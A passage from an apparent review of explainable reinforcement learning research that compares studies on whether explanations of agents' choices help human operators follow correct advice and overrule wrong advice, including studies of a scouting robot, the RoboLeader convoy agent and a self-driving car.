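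A comparison in the Tug of War project suggests the opposite. Dodge and colleagues explained the same agent in two ways, making the shorter explanation by removing most of the search tree from the longer one, so the agent's choices were identical in both. Eleven people saw each version. In their overview of the project, they count 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the longer explanation and 20 that drew on the shorter one. Ten of the 11 people with the longer version made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 with the shorter version.

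A longer explanation gives people more to talk about, and the count doesn't measure whether their statements were correct. The researchers also cut the tree to match what a simpler agent would know, and didn't try to keep the information needed to justify its choice. The result therefore shows that removing information can make people engage less with an explanation, but not that a minimal sufficient explanation would have this effect.

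The tank game would suit the missing test because Anderson and colleagues have released the game and their study materials. One new group could see an MSX comparing the chosen target with each of the other three, and another could see all 24 bars. The groups' predictions would show whether the shorter explanations reduce overload, and their descriptions would show whether anyone still noticed the agent's mistaken penalties for harming its own side.

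## Whether explanations lead operators to rely on an agent at the right times

An operator who understands an agent's priorities still has to decide whether to follow each recommendation. Relying on an agent well means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The overall share of advice that people follow is not enough to tell whether they do both. If an agent is right 15 times out of 20, a person who follows only the 15 correct recommendations follows 75% of the advice, and so does a person who follows 15 at random. An experiment therefore has to include some wrong advice and count the responses to it separately, which the 2009 study at Waterloo did not do.

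### A robot with a faulty camera

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested a simulated robot that scouted buildings for a human teammate. The robot's model was a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the true state and estimates the probability of each state from sensor readings. The model rewarded searching all the buildings, keeping the teammate healthy and saving time.

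Each participant completed three missions of eight buildings. The robot scanned a building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then chose whether to put on protective gear. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the search started over.

One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that failed to detect gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe but never declared a safe one dangerous. Wang, Pynadath and Hill put the faulty version's error rate at 16.7% in a companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*.

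The team compared four kinds of message:

- the robot's verdict without any explanation
- the verdict with readings from two sensors (a weapons detector and the camera) and a comment about the protective gear
- the verdict with readings from three sensors, the third being a microphone that could pick up suspicious conversations
- the verdict with a confidence figure, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment"

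The analysis covered 202 people, each of whom worked with one version of the robot throughout. These are the averages for the faulty robot:

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
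| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

The three-sensor and confidence messages significantly improved trust, decisions and mission success compared with the other two. No message significantly changed how often people followed the advice.

That last result doesn't show how much the explanations changed which advice people followed. Participants had only two options, so they decided correctly if they followed good advice or rejected bad advice. If one recommendation in six was wrong, the averages imply that people without an explanation followed about 78% of the good advice and 57% of the bad. With the confidence figure, they followed about 96% of the good advice and 28% of the bad. These estimates are rough, because participants who had to restart a mission faced some buildings more than once, which could have changed the share of wrong advice. But they suggest that the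 better explanations helped people both follow good advice and reject bad advice.

Reported trust did not distinguish the two robots as well. Without explanations, people rated their trust in the faulty robot at 4.31 and in the flawless one at 6.39. With confidence figures, the ratings were 6.15 and 6.18. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations showed them when to doubt it, which made it more useful. If so, a high rating could be a fair judgement of how safely a person can work with the robot but a poor one of how well it detects gunmen.

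With the flawless robot, the three-sensor and confidence messages made no significant difference to any measure. People followed 93.4% of its advice without an explanation and 87.8% with a confidence figure. That gap could be due to chance, but seeing a confidence figure such as 78% might also lead people to reject correct advice.

None of these messages is a minimal sufficient explanation. A confidence figure contains no reasons, and sensor readings are evidence about the building, not about what the robot expects to gain from its choice. The closest was the comment in the two-sensor message that entering without the gear would be dangerous, but that the gear would slow the person down a little. This comment covered the two reward components in conflict.

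Yet the two-sensor message worked no better than no explanation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the readings. A person who knew the camera was unreliable still couldn't tell whether a particular building was dangerous. The team removed the comment about the gear from the later messages because it was redundant, so nobody tested it separately.

Reward components would also probably help little in this task, because an explanation made from them repeats the robot's mistakes. When the camera misses a gunman, the robot calculates a low risk to its teammate, and the explanation reports that low risk. When the microphone contradicted the camera, its reading and the resulting drop in the robot's confidence each gave people a reason to doubt the recommendation.

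The experiment has some weaknesses. The team added the three-sensor and confidence messages after a first round showed little benefit from the two-sensor message, so the groups took part at different times. The 18 people whose data were incomplete were all in groups with explanations, so the participants left in those groups may have been more patient.

People given the confidence figure also reported understanding how the robot made decisions, although they could not learn from a percentage that the camera was broken. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* similarly points out that the rise in reported trust may not have come from understanding the robot.

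### How much reasoning to show a convoy commander

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, measured complacency as accepting advice that a person should have rejected. Participants supervised a three-vehicle convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader. In each of three missions, RoboLeader suggested six route changes to avoid possible hazards, and four of the suggestions were right.

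A commander messaged participants to say whether each hazard was real or had cleared, so they had enough information to judge every suggestion themselves. But they also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions.

One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. Each group had 20 people.

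In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the original route only. In the second, which had 60 new participants, the map also showed hazards on the alternative route. RoboLeader's explanations were longer then, because they listed every event on both routes and its weight in the recommendation.

| | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Trust score (12 to 84) |
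|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| With the reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| Recommendation only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 51.0 |
| With the reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 51.8 |
| With the reasons and their age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, adding a reason cut the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted by about two-thirds (p = 0.001), and they didn't reject significantly more of the right ones. The reasons probably helped because people could check them. For example, if RoboLeader cited a bomb in an area the commander had reported clear, the suggestion was wrong.

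Adding the age of the information undid most of this benefit (p = 0.016). Wright and colleagues think the age made the situation ambiguous, and that participants deferred to the agent because they couldn't tell how much a four-hour-old report should count.

The group that saw only the reason accepted the fewest wrong suggestions but also reported the least trust. Its trust was significantly lower than that of the group that also saw the age of the information (p = 0.029). A designer who relied on the trust questionnaire would have chosen an explanation that led people to accept more wrong suggestions.

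In the second experiment, the explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. There was less room for improvement, since people who saw only the recommendation accepted just one wrong suggestion in six. They also rejected almost a third of the right ones. Seeing the hazards on both routes seems to have made people more sceptical of all the advice. People in every group made about 13 correct decisions out of 18, compared with 14 to 16 in the first experiment.

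The single reason in the first experiment resembles Elizalde and colleagues' relevant variable. It explains why the original route may be dangerous but doesn't compare it with the alternative, so it doesn't show that changing routes is better. The weighted lists in the second experiment are closer to a full RDX because they include considerations about both routes. Neither experiment shortened a list to the smallest set of considerations that would justify the recommendation.

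### Better predictions without more trust

Madumal and colleagues tested their minimally complete explanations, which keep the two ends of a causal chain but don't prove that an action is best. They split 120 people into four groups and had them watch an agent play StarCraft II. One group could ask "why" and "why not" questions and received the causal explanations. A second received a more detailed version that included smaller actions, and a third received sentences of the form "Action A is likely to increase relevant variable P". The fourth received no explanations.

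Madumal and colleagues measured three things separately, starting with how well participants could predict the agent's actions. Participants watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. Those given causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight right, compared with 4.5 for the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034) and 4.2 for the group without explanations (p = 0.006). The group given the detailed version got 5.1 right, which was not significantly different from any other group.

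The second was satisfaction. On five-point scales, people rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variable sentences for being complete, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. Only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher than with no explanation. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly, even though their predictions did.

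The third was trust. Participants rated how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it was. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction to develop, or that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, understanding it better would have given participants no reason to trust it more. Testing both a strong agent and a weak one could have distinguished these possibilities. Participants never had to decide whether to follow the agent, so the study did not measure reliance.

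The experiment is also a weak test of brevity. In the example about supply depots, the causal chain is so short that the minimally complete explanation leaves nothing out. The relevant-variable sentences used one of Khan and colleagues' templates, but the system did not choose them by checking whether they proved the action was best, so their poor results are weak evidence about the MSE. The follow-up experiment, with 90 people, measured prediction and satisfaction but not trust.

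### Trust in shorter explanations

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, February 2026) directly compared short and long explanations of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. These programs choose plans from a tree of goals, using recorded facts ("beliefs") and preferences.

In one example, an agent collects its staff card so that it can get coffee from the office kitchen. A full explanation of why it collected the card has six parts:

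- it has the goal of getting kitchen coffee
- it has its own card
- a staff card is available
- a colleague with a coffee machine is out of the office
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's
- it prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop

If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program removes whatever doesn't bear on the choice between those two actions. Only two parts of the explanation remain, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it. Winikoff tested the program on 1,000 randomly generated goal trees. The typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once full explanations had more than about ten parts.

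Like an MSX, a contrastive explanation compares an action with one alternative. But the program selects parts by their position in the tree, without adding up values or searching for a smallest sufficient set. It also states the agent's preference for its own card as a fact, without giving the card's advantages or any reason against choosing it.

Winikoff then analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some received full explanations, some contrastive ones and some none. People given contrastive explanations trusted both systems significantly more than people given full ones did (p = 0.009 and p = 0.042), with median scores about half a point higher on a five-point scale. Neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people given no explanation did. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation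 were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none.

People preferred the shorter version in two scenarios, the full version in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it, and left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment would not have been given the reason.

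Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, so higher trust in them may have been appropriate. The study could not show whether the shorter explanations would raise trust in a system that was making a mistake. Participants also did not have to act on any advice. Winikoff excluded 27 people for answering two sets of trust questions inconsistently, which could have affected the comparison.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate an agent that plays video games. In one task in their human study, people use the simple model to work out the agent's next action. In another, people watch paired clips of the original agent and the simple model playing, and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale.

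A path through a decision tree guarantees the tree's action, but not the original agent's, and it may contain unnecessary conditions. Qian and colleagues call the second task, rating clips, "trust calibration", but it doesn't require anyone to accept or reject advice. The ratings would show calibration only if they were higher for good decisions than for bad ones. Being able to predict an agent is no substitute for knowing when to rely on it. One of their agents chose the same action throughout the Ms. Pac-Man games they collected, so anyone could predict it, but few people would want to rely on it.

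### Wrong explanations for correct driving

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that acts correctly but explains itself incorrectly, whereas in the experiments with RoboLeader and the scouting robot, some of the advice was wrong. The 232 participants watched short videos of a simulated self-driving car dealing with hazards such as pedestrians and erratic drivers. Each scenario had three versions with identical driving. In the first, the car correctly described what it was doing and why. In the second, it described its action correctly but gave the wrong reason, and in the third, it got both wrong.

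Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car, more inclined to take control and less satisfied with the explanation. They also lowered people's confidence in the car's driving ability, although its driving had not changed. The effects were larger when the error was more serious or could have led to more harm.

Judged by how well the car drove, these people trusted it too little after a wrong explanation, but their reaction was reasonable. A passenger who hears that the car is slowing for a traffic light, when it is slowing for a pedestrian, cannot know whether the car detected the pedestrian. Whether the error matters depends on how the system produces its explanations. A wrong explanation is evidence of a fault in the decision process if it comes from the values that determine the agent's actions, but if a separate program wrote it, the fault may lie only in that program.

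The car's statements gave descriptions and reasons, but they did not compare actions and were not tested for sufficiency. The result still matters for explanations made from reward components, because an agent can choose well even when its component values are inaccurate. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the tank agent chose sensible targets while its bars showed unnecessary penalties for harming its own side. Operators who notice such errors may start to overrule good decisions.

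Kaufman and colleagues chose driving partly because ordinary people can recognise a wrong explanation of it. They cite earlier research by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended not to notice errors in explanations. The participants in the driving study were mostly young (average age 23.6), and they rated their willingness to rely on the car without ever having to take control of it.

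### Brevity, workload and mistakes

One argument for minimal explanations is that they take less effort to read and so leave people more attention for judging the advice. Winikoff expected contrastive explanations to be more effective for this reason, and Madumal and colleagues shortened causal chains to avoid overwhelming people. Anderson and colleagues' participants reported higher mental demand with reward bars than with saliency maps, which gives some support to the claim about effort. But Winikoff didn't measure workload or reliance, so the higher trust in that study could have had another cause.

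The first RoboLeader experiment measured both decisions and workload. The shorter explanation led to better decisions than the one that added the age of the information, as the argument predicts. But workload does not explain the difference, because neither the participants' ratings nor eye measurements showed a significant difference in workload between the groups. The group with the longer explanation reported less time pressure and frustration, and Wright and colleagues think those participants may have disengaged from the decision. Participants who saw the shortest message, the recommendation alone, wrongly accepted it most often.

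The length of the scouting robot's messages was also a poor predictor of how well they worked. A single sentence about confidence and a longer report from three sensors worked about equally well, while a report from two sensors did not help. Messages helped when they gave people grounds to accept some recommendations and reject others.

The confidence figure helped people reject bad advice, and so did RoboLeader's single reason, even though it was selected to support the recommendation. These results conflict with the argument that all short explanations increase trust without helping people catch mistakes, because a program that selects reasons to support an action may leave out the facts against it. Winikoff's results are consistent with short explanations increasing trust, but they can't show whether the explanations help people catch mistakes, because the systems in the scenarios made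 none.

However, RoboLeader's participants had an independent source of information. An operator who knows that a supporting reason is false can use it to spot a mistake. The reason is much less useful when the operator cannot check it, as with the course-completion chances shown to the Waterloo students.

### Whether naming disadvantages would help

The negative part of an MSX lists the critical disadvantages of the action, which partly answers the objection that the MSX hides unfavourable facts. In the earlier drone example, the list includes crash risk, so an operator who thinks the drone is taking too much risk can overrule the drone.

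The negative part works less well when the agent has underestimated a danger. Suppose a new crane makes the straight route so dangerous that its true crash penalty is 70, which would make the detour better by 7. A faulty sensor misses the crane, so the drone estimates the penalty at 4.5. The estimated difference in crash risk between the routes is only 0.5, less than the difference of 1 for noise. The positive part of the MSX becomes {delivery} and the negative part becomes {noise}, so the explanation doesn't mention crashes, although crash risk is the reason the recommendation is wrong.

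A full RDX would include the difference of 0.5, and an operator who could see the crane might realise that this was far too small. An MSE would also reveal the mistake, because it would have to include the term for not crashing. If a crash has a penalty of 100, an expected penalty of 4.5 means that the drone estimates a 95.5% chance of avoiding one. Leaving out that term would reduce the lower bound on the action's value by 95.5, which is more than the action's estimated lead of 58.5 over the detour. The MSE would present the term as a point in the action's favour, but the operator could see the crane and dispute it.

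None of the experiments on trust and reliance described here gave people an MSX, so they don't show whether its negative part helps operators reject bad advice. RoboLeader's task could be adapted to test this. One group would see only the positive part of an MSX, another both parts, and a third the full RDX. Some of the wrong suggestions should come from a trade-off the operator would reject, and others from a hazard the agent has missed. The negative part should help operators catch the first kind of mistake, but it could make the second harder to notice by drawing attention to a different disadvantage.
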